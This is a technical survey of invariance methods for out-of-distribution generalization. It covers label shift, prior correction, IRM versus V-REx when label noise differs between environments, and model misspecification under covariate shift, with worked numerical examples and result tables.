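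With priors of 0.5 and 0.9 and perfectly matched representations, the bound gives a minimum of 7.3% for the sum of the two error rates. The sum is actually at least 40%, the difference between the priors, because matching forces the classifier to predict label 1 equally often in both environments. This simpler argument also covers noisy labels. In general, the sum of the errors is at least the difference in priors minus the largest difference between the two environments in the probability of any set of representation values.

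Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose, and their example shows that matching can fail even when label frequencies are equal. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. On the original inputs, the rule "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" makes no errors. Adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs spreads both evenly between 0 and 1, so the distributions match perfectly, but the labels are reversed. Any classifier is then wrong about each value in exactly one environment, so its two error rates add up to 100%. The bound is still zero, because the label frequencies are equal.

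They also trained DANN on four transfers between MNIST and two other collections of digit images, USPS and SVHN. Target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten or so iterations and then declined slowly, while source accuracy kept improving. The decline fits the theorem, but these collections differ in how the digits look as well as in how often each one occurs, so the experiment doesn't show that label shift alone caused it.

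Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extended the bound to any number of classes and to noisy labels. They also showed that the bound applies to the conditional domain-adversarial network (CDAN), which matches the representation and the predicted label jointly, using predictions because the target has no labels. If CDAN matches them perfectly, the predicted labels have the same frequencies in both environments, even when the true label frequencies differ.

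### Matching within each class

Matching P(Φ(X)|Y) avoids this conflict, because the distribution within a class doesn't depend on how common the class is. Under a pure label shift, every representation meets this requirement. If P(z|Y) changes too, as in the scanner example, the requirement excludes z and keeps x.

Some methods try to match P(Φ(X)) as well. Wang, Loog and van Gemert (2020), in *Respecting Domain Relations*, list three such methods, called SCA, MDA and DICA. With two classes, if P(φ|Y) is the same in both environments, then

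P_S(φ) − P_T(φ) = (π_S − π_T) · [P(φ|Y=1) − P(φ|Y=0)]

When the priors differ, this is zero everywhere only if the representation has the same distribution in both classes, which makes it useless for telling them apart. Luo and Ren (2024) prove the corresponding result for more than two classes in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, if the class distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others.

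Even a perfect match within each class doesn't correct the classifier for a change in label frequencies. Matching keeps the first term of the log-odds the same across environments, but the second term, which depends on the prior, stays at its training value. In the example with normal distributions, x satisfies the criterion exactly, but a classifier trained at prior 0.5 keeps its threshold of 0 and has an error of 15.9% at prior 0.9, where the lowest possible error is 7.0%.

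Whether matching within each class is appropriate also depends on the causal direction. The probabilities in the scanner example would be the same if z were a gene variant that causes the disease, x were a symptom, and the variant were more common in the second population. The change would then be a covariate shift in z, and z would be a legitimate input, but matching within each class would still reject it. Both causal explanations give the same data distribution, so no statistical test can distinguish them. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that when inputs are discrete and only P(X) changes, matching P(Φ(X)|Y) rejects every informative representation for almost every pair of input distributions, even though P(Y|X) is stable.

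### Correcting the prior

If the target prior is known, the correction only requires subtracting the log-odds of the training prior from the classifier's log-odds and adding those of the target prior. The remedies differ mainly in what target data they use to find the target prior.

For cases with no target data, Wang and colleagues propose hypothesis invariance, which requires the most probable label for each value of the representation to be the same in every environment, though its probability may differ. In the example with normal distributions, x fails even this weaker condition, because the most probable label differs between environments when x is between −1.10 and 0. A coarser representation that records only whether x is above ERM's threshold of −0.42 satisfies the condition, but narrowly, because label 1 has probability 0.49 below the threshold when its prior is 0.9.

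In training, Wang and colleagues substitute a different condition. Their loss penalizes differences between the predicted probabilities for pairs of examples with the same true label. This makes predictions consistent within each class, but it can't provide information about how common each class will be in the target.

*Domain Generalization under Conditional and Label Shifts via Variational Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) combines matching within classes with an explicit correction for label frequencies. The method approximates the distribution of the representation given the input and label by a normal distribution, and pulls these approximations towards a common one in all training environments. A separate decoder for each environment reconstructs the input from the representation, which makes the encoder less likely to discard too much information. The encoder takes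 the label as an input, so a second network supplies a provisional label at test time. Finally, the method multiplies each class probability by the ratio of that class's frequency in the environment to its pooled frequency.

That last formula assumes that P(Φ(X)) matches across environments too, which Luo and Ren's result rules out when label frequencies differ. In the normal example with a pooled prior of 0.7, a case with x = 1 has a pooled probability of 0.945. Multiplying by 0.9/0.7 gives 1.22, which is not a probability. Dividing by the sum of the reweighted values for both classes gives the correct value, 0.985. Skipping this division doesn't change which class ranks highest. The larger limitation is that the formula needs the environment's label frequencies, which researchers can count in the training data but not in a new environment without labels.

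**Unlabelled target data.** Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to estimate the target's label frequencies from a classifier's predictions. The method assumes that P(X|Y) stays fixed. In matrix form, the ratios of target to source label frequencies are

w = C⁻¹μ

where C is the source confusion matrix, which gives the frequency of each combination of predicted and true label, and μ contains the frequencies of the predicted labels in the target. The classifier may be biased or inaccurate as long as C is invertible. With two classes, this means only that its predictions must carry some information about the label.

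In the normal example, the classifier with threshold 0 predicts label 1 for 84.1% of cases with label 1 and 15.9% of the others. At a target prior of 0.9, it predicts label 1 for 77.3% of all cases. Solving 0.773 = 0.841π + 0.159(1 − π) gives π = 0.9. Adding 2.20 to the log-odds then lowers the error from 15.9% to 7.0%. The estimate depends on the distribution of x for each label staying the same. If the mean of x for label 1 had also fallen from 1 to 0.5, the estimated prior would be 0.70.

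Tachet des Combes and colleagues relax the assumption to generalized label shift, which requires only that P(Φ(X)|Y) be the same in both environments for some representation Φ, so the raw inputs may look quite different. They estimate the ratios w during training, reweight the source so that each class has its estimated target frequency, and match the target's representations to the reweighted source's. If generalized label shift holds, the reweighted distributions must match. A match implies generalized label shift only under further conditions, for instance that the classes occupy separate regions of the representation.

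To test this, they made 100 transfer tasks from MNIST and USPS by choosing random subsets of the classes, which varied the amount of label shift. The reweighted version of DANN beat the original on all 100 tasks, by 6.55 percentage points on average, and the gain grew with the difference in label frequencies. The reweighted CDAN beat the original CDAN on 94 tasks, with an average gain of 2.25 points. These results are stronger evidence than Zhao and colleagues' falling accuracy curves, because here the amount of label shift was varied deliberately.

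Another test used only 30% of the source examples from half of the classes. On digits, DANN scored 83.2%, and reweighting added 9.3 points. On Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, DANN scored 51.8%, barely above the 51.3% of a network with no adaptation, while the reweighted version scored 57.6%. Using the true ratios instead of estimates raised that to 60.9%, so estimation errors lowered accuracy by about three points. All these figures are the best test accuracy reached during training. Someone without target labels would not know when to stop, and plain DANN would probably do worse because its accuracy tends to fall as training continues.

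Most of the benefit comes from the matching step. On the unbalanced digits, applying the true ratios only to the matching loss raised DANN from 83.2% to 94.4%, while reweighting only the classification loss gave 84.5%. The classification weights treat all classes as equally common instead of using the target's frequencies. This suits the guarantee Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove, that under generalized label shift the source and target errors add up to at most twice the error on the worst class. But it leaves the classifier with a uniform prior, which in the normal example means a threshold of 0, so the estimated ratios would have to be used again to adjust the final log-odds.

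Jiang and Veitch train two sets of features, one meant to be stable and one whose relationship to the label varies between environments, and then fit a linear layer to a small labelled sample from the new environment. If label frequencies are the same in every environment, the best stable predictor in one training environment is also the best stable predictor in all the others. They do not extend this guarantee to unequal frequencies, but they argue that removing the unstable features should still help, and their experiments support this.

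Correcting only the prior takes little data, because with two classes the prior is a single number. In a random sample of 100 labelled cases from an environment with prior 0.9, the observed frequency has a standard error of 0.03. Even if the estimate is off by two standard errors, the corrected classifier in the normal example misclassifies less than 8% of cases.

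## Noise levels that differ between environments (2020–2026)

Even when label frequencies are not an issue, a good predictor can have different risks in different environments because of noise. Let X1 be the setting of a heater, Y the temperature of the room and X2 the reading of a thermometer. Draughts make the temperature harder to predict from the setting in some buildings than in others, although the heater has the same average effect in all of them. Such data are domain-heteroskedastic, which means that the label has irreducible noise whose size differs between environments. If the size is the same everywhere, the data are domain-homoskedastic. (Noise that varies with the input is a separate problem, covered in a later section.)

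When the noise level differs between environments (domain-heteroskedastic noise), methods that look for an invariant function, such as IRM, can accept a predictor that methods that look for an invariant risk, such as V-REx, reject. The heater's average effect is one such predictor.

### When equal risks identify the causes

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues proved two theorems about predictors whose risks are exactly equal across environments. Both assume that the inputs include all causes of Y, that environments differ only by interventions on the inputs, and that Y is equally predictable at every input value.

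Theorem 1 covers linear models under squared error. If the environments include three different interventions on each input, each fixing that input at a constant, then only the true causal coefficients give equal risks. The three-variable model, with X1 = N1, Y = X1 + NY and X2 = Y + N2, shows why. If an intervention fixes X2 at x, the predictor aX1 + bX2 has risk

(a − 1)² Var(N1) + Var(NY) + b²x²

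For any b, the risk is the same whether X2 is fixed at 1 or at −1, so two interventions may not be enough. A third intervention, fixing X2 at 2, changes the risk unless b = 0. Interventions on X1 then force a = 1 in the same way. In general, the risk is a quadratic function of the value at which the variable is fixed, and a quadratic takes the same value at no more than two points.

Theorem 2 drops the assumption of linearity and allows any strictly proper scoring rule, a loss that only the true probabilities minimize on average. It requires a predictor to have equal risk under every possible intervention on the inputs. The true mechanism for Y meets this requirement because Y is equally predictable everywhere. Any other predictor differs from the mechanism at some input value, and it has a higher risk in the environment that fixes the inputs at that value. Krueger and colleagues offer this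 theorem only as insight, since it needs infinitely many environments.

These results require less than ICP because they compare one number per environment instead of the whole distribution of errors. But like ICP, they assume that no environment changes the noise in Y.

### When the noise in the label changes

Krueger and colleagues also worked out what happens without that assumption. In the three-variable model, the risk of the predictor aX1 + bX2 is, as before, a sum of three variance terms:

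R = (a + b − 1)² Var(N1) + (b − 1)² Var(NY) + b² Var(N2)

If only Var(N2) differs between environments, the risks are equal only when b = 0. The risk is then lowest at a = 1, which gives the causal predictor. If only Var(NY) differs, the risks are equal only when b = 1. The risk is then a² Var(N1) + Var(N2), which is lowest at a = 0, giving the anticausal predictor X2.

In the earlier example, where the variance of NY rises from 1 to 4 and the other variances stay at 1, the causal predictor has risks 1 and 4, and the anticausal predictor has risk 1 in both environments. V-REx gradually approaches the anticausal predictor as its penalty grows. The two coefficients always add up to 1 here. ERM already underuses the true cause, X1, giving it a coefficient of 0.286, and V-REx lowers this to 0.133 at a penalty weight of 100 and 0.034 at 10,000.

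IRM rejects X2 alone because the slope in a regression of Y on X2 is Var(Y)/Var(X2), which is 2/3 in the first environment and 5/6 in the second. The slope on X1 alone is 1 in both. IRMv1 also selects X1, because its gradient is zero in both environments for only two linear predictors, X1 and the constant zero, and X1 has the lower total risk (5 against 7).

IRM's advantage depends on the label being a number, because with two classes the noise level also determines the mean. Suppose random flips changed 10% of the labels in one Colored MNIST training set and 25% in the other. An image of a digit from 5 to 9 has preliminary label 1, so its final label would be 1 with probability 0.9 in one set and 0.75 in the other. The shape would still indicate the more probable label in both sets, but a representation of shape would fail IRM's constraint, since the probabilities differ. V-REx would do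 no better, because a rule that gives probability p to the label indicated by the shape has equal cross-entropy risks only at p = 1/2, where it ignores the shape.

### The simulations

Krueger and colleagues compared IRM and V-REx on linear models from Arjovsky and colleagues in which Y has several causes and several effects. In some versions a hidden variable affects both the inputs and Y, and in others each input is a mixture of causes and effects. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated weights, averaged over seven trials. The last column shows a variant of V-REx that subtracts Var(Y) from each environment's risk before comparing the risks.

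| Noise that changes | Version | Weights | IRM | V-REx | V-REx with Var(Y) subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the effects | Separate inputs | Causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.816 |
| In the effects | Separate inputs | Effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| In the effects | Mixed inputs | Causes | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.919 |
| In the effects | Separate inputs, hidden variable | Causes | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.915 |
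| In the effects | Separate inputs, hidden variable | Effects | 0.006 | 0.004 | 1.113 |
| In the effects | Mixed inputs, hidden variable | Causes | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.937 |
| In the label | Separate inputs | Causes | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.771 |
| In the label | Separate inputs | Effects | 0.103 | 19.152 | 1.036 |
| In the label | Mixed inputs | Causes | 0.039 | 7.765 | 0.860 |

The two methods are about equally accurate when the label noise is constant, but V-REx is far worse when the noise differs between environments. The reported error in its weights on the causes fits the derivation less well. If V-REx had switched completely to the effects, those weights would be zero, and their mean squared error would equal the average square of the true weights. The reported error is only 0.039, so unless the true weights were small, V-REx failed here in some other way.

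Subtracting Var(Y) was meant to allow for different noise levels. It works in the three-variable model if only the variance of NY changes, because the causal predictor's adjusted risk is then −Var(N1) in every environment. It fails if the variance of N1 changes as well. When both variances rise from 10 to 20, the causal predictor's adjusted risk changes from −10 to −20. Among predictors whose adjusted risk is equal across environments, the constant zero and 2·X1 have the lowest actual risk.

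The subtraction also did harm where the label noise was constant. It can only have an effect if Var(Y) differs between environments, so the causes must have varied more in some environments than in others. If the variances of N1 and N2 rise together from 1 to 4, requiring equal adjusted risks selects X2. This gives each weight an error of 1, close to the reported errors.

Varying noise did not always put V-REx at a disadvantage. Krueger and colleagues also trained agents on simulated control tasks, adding copies of some state variables whose scale differed between environments. V-REx outperformed both IRM and ERM. The researchers argue that covariate shift and uneven noise both arise naturally in such tasks, and that the benefit of handling the shift outweighed the harm from the noise. But the environments differed by design only in the scale of the copied variables, so this was not a controlled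 test of changing label noise.

### Every combination of changing noise

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) treats environments as random draws from a larger population. Its method minimizes the level that a predictor's risk stays below with a chosen probability. As this probability approaches 1, the method approaches the predictor with the lowest risk among those with equal risk in every environment.

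They prove that for a linear equation for Y this is the causal predictor under two main conditions. First, the causal predictor's risk must be equal across environments, which rules out changing label noise. Second, no other linear predictor may have a risk that is equal across environments and no higher than the causal predictor's. The second condition replaces the three interventions per input in Theorem 1. In a simulation with 1,000 environments that differed only in the variance of N2, the coefficients approached 1 on X1 and 0 on X2, consistent with the theorem.

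Eastwood and colleagues also list the equal-risk solution of the three-variable model for every combination of changing variances. The table gives their list with one correction and adds the linear predictor that IRM selects. In each row, the variances in the first column vary independently across several environments, and the others stay at 1.

| Noise that changes | Lowest-risk predictor with equal risks | Predictor selected by IRM |
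|---|---|---|
| N1 | ½·X1 + ½·X2 | ½·X1 + ½·X2 |
| N2 | X1 | X1 |
| N1 and N2 | X1 | X1 |
| NY | X2 | X1 |
| N1 and NY | X2 | X1 |
| N2 and NY | none | X1 |
| N1, N2 and NY | none | X1 |

The correction concerns the first row, where equal risks require a + b = 1. Eastwood and colleagues conclude that the solution is X1 if Var(NY) is smaller than Var(N2), X2 if it is larger, and any mixture if they are equal. But when both variances are 1, X1 and X2 each have risk 1, while the even mixture has risk 1/2. In general, the best weight on X2 is Var(NY)/(Var(NY) + Var(N2)). This is also the ERM solution, so neither penalty has any effect when only N1 changes, and the model still depends partly on X2, an effect of Y.

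When two noise variances change together or in opposite directions, predictors other than the causal one can also satisfy an invariance penalty. If Var(N1) rises from 1 to 4 while Var(N2) falls from 4 to 1, the predictor X1 + X2/6 has risk 0.83 in both environments, below the causal predictor's risk of 1. IRM has a similar weakness in the row for N2 and NY. If both of those variances rise by the same factor, the best coefficients on X1 and X2 stay the same, so IRM accepts a predictor that uses both variables.

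### Is choosing the effect a failure?

Eastwood and colleagues reply that IRM has the advantage for finding the causes of Y, because it makes a weaker assumption about noise, but that X2 can be the better choice if the goal is stable accuracy in new environments. The risk of X2 is Var(N2) however noisy Y becomes, while the risk of X1 is Var(NY), which may have no limit. This is why the thermometer is still a good guide to the temperature in very draughty buildings, where the heater setting is not.

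This reply is consistent with V-REx's premise that test environments differ in the same ways as training environments, but perhaps by more. If only NY varies in training, the method prepares for larger changes in NY. When Var(NY) is 100, X1 has risk 100 and X2 still has risk 1.

The argument favors X1 instead if the noise in X2 can change. If a batch of faulty thermometers raises Var(N2) to 100, X2 has a risk of 100, while X1 keeps its risk of 1 to 4. Nothing in the training data would indicate this, because N2 had the same variance in both environments. If the variances of NY and N2 can both grow without limit, every linear predictor has unbounded risk, because limiting the effect of NY requires b = 1 and limiting the effect of N2 requires b = 0. So the reply justifies using X2 only for someone who knows enough about the thermometers to expect the process producing X2 to stay the same, which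 equal training risks cannot show.

### Subtracting the best achievable risk

Another way to allow for noise is to compare regrets. A predictor's regret in an environment is its risk minus the lowest risk that any allowed predictor achieves there. A minimax-regret objective minimizes the largest regret over the environments, so it doesn't penalize a predictor for noise that no predictor could remove.

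Using regret instead of risk solves a problem that V-REx has even without spurious features. Krueger and colleagues warn that V-REx can't separate inherent noise from underfitting and may make predictions equally bad in every environment. Suppose X1 is the only input, and the variances of N1 and NY are 4 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 4 in the other. The causal predictor, X1, has risks 1 and 4. Predicting either zero or 2·X1 gives risk 5 in both environments. No other multiple of X1 has equal risks, so a strong enough penalty pushes the model towards one of these two. The regrets of aX1 are 4(a − 1)² and (a − 1)², which are both zero for the causal predictor, where a = 1.

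When X2 is also available, minimizing regret no longer gives the causal predictor. In the earlier example, where only Var(NY) changes, from 1 to 4, the best predictor in each environment uses both inputs. Its risk is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second.

| Predictor | Risks | Regrets |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1, 4 | 0.5, 3.2 |
| X2 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.2 |
| 0.316·X1 + 0.684·X2 (minimax regret) | 0.57, 0.87 | 0.07, 0.07 |

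The minimax-regret solution is close to the ERM solution, which gives X1 a weight of 0.286. Minimising regret doesn't favour the cause, X1, because a predictor that uses X2 can avoid part of the error due to noise in Y. As Var(NY) grows, the regret of predicting from X2 approaches zero and the regret of predicting from X1 grows without limit, which supports Eastwood and colleagues' reply.

In this example, the noise that remains given the causes is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. Subtracting it from each environment's risk would make the adjusted risk of X1 zero in both, so requiring equal adjusted risks would select X1. But calculating that noise requires knowing which inputs are the causes.

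IRM avoids this circularity by comparing a predictor only with others built on the same representation. Its constraint amounts to zero regret in every environment, meaning that none of those other predictors does better in any environment. X1 satisfies the constraint because no other function of X1 predicts Y better in either environment. No nonzero multiple of X2 satisfies it, because the multiple that best predicts Y differs between the two environments.

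### Requiring equal coefficients and equal risks

Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, combine the two criteria. They fit a separate linear regression in each environment and accept a set of inputs only if both the coefficients and the risks agree. For two environments, their score for a set is

‖β₁ − β₂‖² + ρ(ν₁ − ν₂)²

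where β₁ and β₂ are the coefficient vectors, ν₁ and ν₂ the risks, and ρ a weight with default value 1. A mixed-integer program, an optimization problem that includes yes-or-no choices, searches for the best set. It can rule out many sets without checking them individually and certify that its answer is optimal.

The additional risk condition helps when coefficients agree by coincidence. In one example, Y = X1 + NY in both environments, where N1 and NY have variance 1. The equation for X2 is Y + N2 in the first environment and 0.5Y + N2 in the second, and the variance of N2 falls from 2 to 1.5. The slope of Y on X2 is 1/2 in both environments, but the risks are 1 and 1.5, so a test of coefficients alone would accept X2 while the combined test rejects it. EILLS, a 2024 method that compares only coefficients, often included X2 in simulations based on this example with 500 samples per environment.

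Comparing coefficients fitted separately in each environment also detects changes that do not show up in the residuals of a pooled regression. In another of their examples, X2 is the sum of X1 and noise U. The variance of X1 rises from 1 to 4 while that of U falls from 4 to 1. The slope of Y on X2 rises from 1/5 to 4/5, but the pooled regression's residuals have the same distribution in both environments. ICP's fast test therefore accepts both X1 alone and X2 alone, and ICP returns no inputs because the two sets have none in common.

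However, Zhang and colleagues assume that the noise in Y has the same distribution in every environment. In the example where Var(NY) rises from 1 to 4, the scores with ρ = 1 are:

| Inputs in the set | Coefficient part | Risk part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| X1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| X2 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The coefficient part alone would lead to the right answer, since X1 has a perfect score on it and predicts better than the empty set of inputs. Adding the risk part gives X2 the best score and X1 the same score as the empty set. The estimator minimizes average risk plus a multiple of this combined score. Without its separate penalty on the number of inputs, it would choose X2 alone once that multiple exceeds about 0.3.

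Their second procedure tests each input separately. It finds the lowest score among sets that leave the input out, and identifies the input as a cause if that score is too high. When label noise changes, no set has a score of zero, so with enough data the procedure should identify both X1 and X2 as causes. ICP returns no causes in this situation, which is the safer error.

### How baseline risk enters V-REx

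*From Objectives to What Models Learn* shows which part of the V-REx penalty pulls a model towards X2. For a single input with coefficient β, half the squared error in environment e is

ℓₑ = Lₑ − cₑβ + ½qₑβ²

Here Lₑ is the baseline risk, the loss from always predicting zero, cₑ is the mean of the input times Y, and qₑ is the mean of the squared input. The variance of ℓₑ across environments contains the term −2·Cov(Lₑ, cₑ)·β. If environments with a higher baseline risk also have a larger cₑ, the penalty falls as β rises from zero, so it favors a model that uses the input slightly over one that ignores it.

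That is the case for X2 when Var(NY) rises from 1 to 4. The baseline risk rises from 1 to 2.5 and cₑ from 2 to 5, so their covariance is 1.125. ERM's initial pull towards X2 is 3.5, and the penalty adds 2.25 times its weight, so a weight of about 1.6 doubles the pull. For X1, neither cₑ nor qₑ changes, so the penalty is the same whatever X1's coefficient is.

The paper removes this term by assuming that all environments have the same baseline risk. Under that assumption, V-REx gradually shrinks the coefficient of an input whose cₑ varies, as intended. The paper's main experiments also use this assumption when comparing V-REx with other penalties, so the comparison doesn't measure what happens when baseline risks differ.

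### Changing noise as evidence about causes

A change in label noise also carries information about the causes of Y, which a method can use if it models all the variables together. In the three-variable model with normal noise, the log of the joint density is, apart from a constant,

−½ · [ X1²/Var(N1) + (Y − X1)²/Var(NY) + (X2 − Y)²/Var(N2) ]

If only Var(NY) changes, the difference between the two environments' log densities depends on the data only through (Y − X1)². This term identifies the equation that connects Y to its cause, X1, and doesn't involve X2. V-REx discards this information when it reduces each environment to a single risk.

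Montagna's theorem on causal graphs uses the same idea. Its proof compares the base environment with each of the two others. For each comparison, it takes the second derivatives of the difference in log density at the point where every noise term equals its mean. This gives a matrix of the form JᵀΩJ, where J describes how each noise term depends on the observed variables, and Ω is diagonal, with one entry for the change in each noise term. If the ratio between a noise term's entries in the two Ω matrices is different for every variable, the two comparisons together determine J up to the order and scale of its rows. The absence of causal loops then fixes the order, and the nonzero entries of J show which variables cause which.

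If two noise terms change in the same proportions between environments, the proof no longer separates them. The method also needs the joint distribution of all the variables, whereas IRM and V-REx need only a predictor and a loss. Montagna tested the theory on synthetic data.

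## Models too simple for the true relationship under covariate shift (2020–2026)

An invariance penalty can reject a true cause even when the environments differ only by covariate shift, which leaves P(Y|X), including the label noise, unchanged. Krueger and colleagues conclude in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that IRM should not improve on ERM in this setting, because the inputs already have a stable relationship to the label. This reasoning assumes that the model class, the set of functions the model can represent, contains the true relationship. If it does not, the model is misspecified, and its best fit can differ between environments even though P(Y|X) is the same in all of them.

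### When the model class is rich enough

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared how much data the two methods need under covariate shift. They assume that the model class is finite and contains the true mean of Y given X, and that every environment covers the same inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, ERM comes within ν of the lowest possible risk once the number of examples exceeds

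(8L²/ν²) · log(2|H|/δ)

Here |H| is the number of functions in the class and L is a bound on the loss. For IRM the 2 becomes a 4, and there is a second minimum that doesn't depend on |H|. In a large class the two methods' requirements are almost the same, so neither has a real advantage.

Ahuja and colleagues compared IRM and ERM on a version of Colored MNIST without label noise. They coloured the digits at random, then kept or dropped each image depending on whether its colour matched its label. Colour matched the label in 90% of the remaining images in one training set, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test set. The shape determines the label exactly, so colour adds no information once the shape is known, and P(Y|X) is the same in all three sets. IRM and ERM had similar test errors at training sizes from 1,000 to 60,000. IRM did better on the original Colored MNIST and two other versions,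 where P(Y|X) differs between sets.

### Fitting a line to a curve

Let Y = X² exactly, with X spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the first environment and between 1 and 2 in the second. The model can only fit a straight line. The table gives the risk and IRMv1 gradient of four lines in each environment.

| Line | Risks | IRMv1 gradients |
|---|---|---|
| x − 1/6 (best in the first environment) | 0.006, 1.34 | 0, −3 |
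| 3x − 13/6 (best in the second) | 1.34, 0.006 | 2.33, 0 |
| 2x − 2/3 (best on the pooled data) | 0.089, 0.089 | 1/3, −1/3 |
| 0.351 − 0.217x (IRMv1 with a very large penalty) | 0.14, 6.20 | 0, 0 |

The best slopes in the two environments are 1 and 3, so IRM with linear classifiers rejects X, the only cause of Y. If the classifier could be any function, x² would be best in both environments and IRM would accept X. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) notes more generally that the set of invariant predictors depends on which classifiers and representations the user allows.

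The IRMv1 penalty for the pooled line is 1/9 in each environment. As the penalty weight grows, the solution moves to the last line in the table, which slopes downwards even though Y rises with X. That line is hardly better than predicting zero everywhere, which has risks of 0.2 and 6.2.

V-REx keeps the pooled line at every penalty weight, because that line's risk is 4/45 in both environments. The equal risks depend on the symmetry of the example. If the second environment covers the range from 1 to 3, the pooled line has risks of 0.32 and 0.54, and V-REx tilts it to fit the second environment better and the first worse.

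Krueger and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because a model with limited capacity then uses more of it on inputs that are rare in training. In their toy example, a model must guess which of two kinds of input it will get, and the two possible mistakes have different losses. Guessing each kind with a certain probability gives the same risk however common each kind is, and also gives the lowest worst-case risk. A model trained with ERM always makes the guess with the lower average loss on the pooled data. The benefit disappears if the higher risk comes from noise, as in the previous section.

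They also added covariate shift to Colored MNIST, for example by giving the two training sets different mixtures of digits, while the relationship between colour and label still changed. V-REx outperformed IRM in all three variants. When the imbalance was strong, none of 340 settings for IRM beat guessing, while V-REx beat it with 24% of settings in the digit variant, 4% in another and 2% in the third. A neural network can represent the rule based on shape, so misspecification in the strict sense doesn't explain IRM's failure here. V-REx was also hard to tune, as its low success rates show.

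### A definition that needs no environments

Statisticians had described the same effect for ordinary regression. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) shows that the slope of a least-squares line depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true mean of Y is a nonlinear function of them. Two studies with the same variables and the same model can therefore report different slopes without contradicting each other. Researchers who combine such studies call these differences "parameter heterogeneity", but they may result only from differences in the studies' input distributions.

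*Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) defines a fitted quantity, such as a slope, as well-specified if it takes the same value for every distribution of the inputs. Under a pure covariate shift, IRM's constraint checks the same property at only a few input distributions, one per environment. A failure is then evidence that the model class is too small, but it is not evidence against X as a cause.

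Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) avoid the confusion in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* by defining covariate shift in terms of the best predictor among all functions. This predictor must be the same in every environment, wherever that environment has inputs. The quadratic example meets the condition because the best unrestricted predictor is x² in every environment.

### Omitted and mismeasured causes

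A slope can also change because the data lack a cause of Y or contain only a noisy measurement of one. In both cases the equation for Y stays the same, as in the quadratic example, but here P(Y|X) for the observed inputs changes.

For the heater from the previous section, suppose the room temperature is Y = X + Z + NY, where X is the heater setting and Z is the unrecorded effect of the weather. In one building, the occupants turn the heater up on cold days, so the average of Z for a given setting is −0.5X. In another, a timer controls the heater, and Z is independent of X. The slope of Y on X is 0.5 in the first building and 1 in the second. Patel (2026) notes in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that the relationship between Y and any one cause generally varies if the distribution of the other causes shifts.

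An omitted cause doesn't always change the slope. If Z is independent of X in both buildings and only its variance differs, omitting it produces the changing label noise described in the previous section. If Z has the same relationship to X in every environment, comparing environments won't reveal the omission.

For prediction, 0.5 is the right slope in the first building. Buja and colleagues therefore reject the term "omitted variables bias" in descriptive work and treat slopes with and without Z as answers to different questions. IRM is correct to reject X here by its own standard, because a predictor that uses only the setting would fail in the other building.

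For a mismeasured cause, let T be the true cause, Y = T + NY, and let the data contain only W = T + M, where M is measurement error. If the means are zero and T, NY and M are independent, the slope of Y on W is

Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(M))

With Var(M) = 1, raising Var(T) from 1 to 4 raises the slope from 1/2 to 4/5, even though the instrument and the effect of T on Y stay the same. IRM rejects W for the same reason it rejects X2 in the three-variable model: W is an effect of the quantity that matters, here T.

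The result of V-REx in this example depends on which variance changes between environments. The predictor aW has risk (1 − a)² Var(T) + Var(NY) + a² Var(M). If only Var(T) changes, the risks are equal only when a = 1, the true effect of T. If only Var(M) changes, because one environment has a worse instrument, the risks are equal only when a = 0, so V-REx discards the measurement.

| Source of the changing slope | Slopes in the example | Does P(Y given observed inputs) change? | Remedy |
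|---|---|---|---|
| A line fitted to a curve | 1, 3 | no | a richer model class |
| An omitted cause | 0.5, 1 | yes | record the cause |
| A mismeasured cause | 0.5, 0.8 | yes | measure it better |

A richer model class doesn't help in the last two rows. If all the variables are normally distributed, the mean of Y given the observed input is already a straight line in each environment, and the lines differ.

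### Richer models and weighted data

In the quadratic example, adding an x² term solves the problem for IRM, V-REx and ERM alike, because the model then contains the true function. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) say in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that very large models tend to withstand covariate shift better partly because they come closer to containing the true function. But size doesn't guarantee this, since a class of smooth functions, however flexible, doesn't contain a relationship that jumps.

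The classical alternative keeps the simple model and weights the data. According to Gogolashvili and colleagues, Shimodaira showed in 2000 that a misspecified model fitted without weights approaches the best approximation for the training inputs, which may be a poor one for the test inputs. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by

w(x) = P_test(x) / P_train(x)

The weighted training loss is then an unbiased estimate of the test risk. Suppose the training inputs in the quadratic example are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and the test inputs evenly from 1 to 2. The weights are 0 below 1 and 2 above it, and the weighted fit is 3x − 13/6. Weighting lowers the test risk from 0.089 to 0.006 but discards half of the training data.

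Gogolashvili and colleagues extended the result to kernel ridge regression, a flexible method for fitting functions. With enough data, it converges to the function in its class that best approximates the true one under the chosen weights. If the class contains the true function, every choice of weights leads to the same answer, so the correction is unnecessary.

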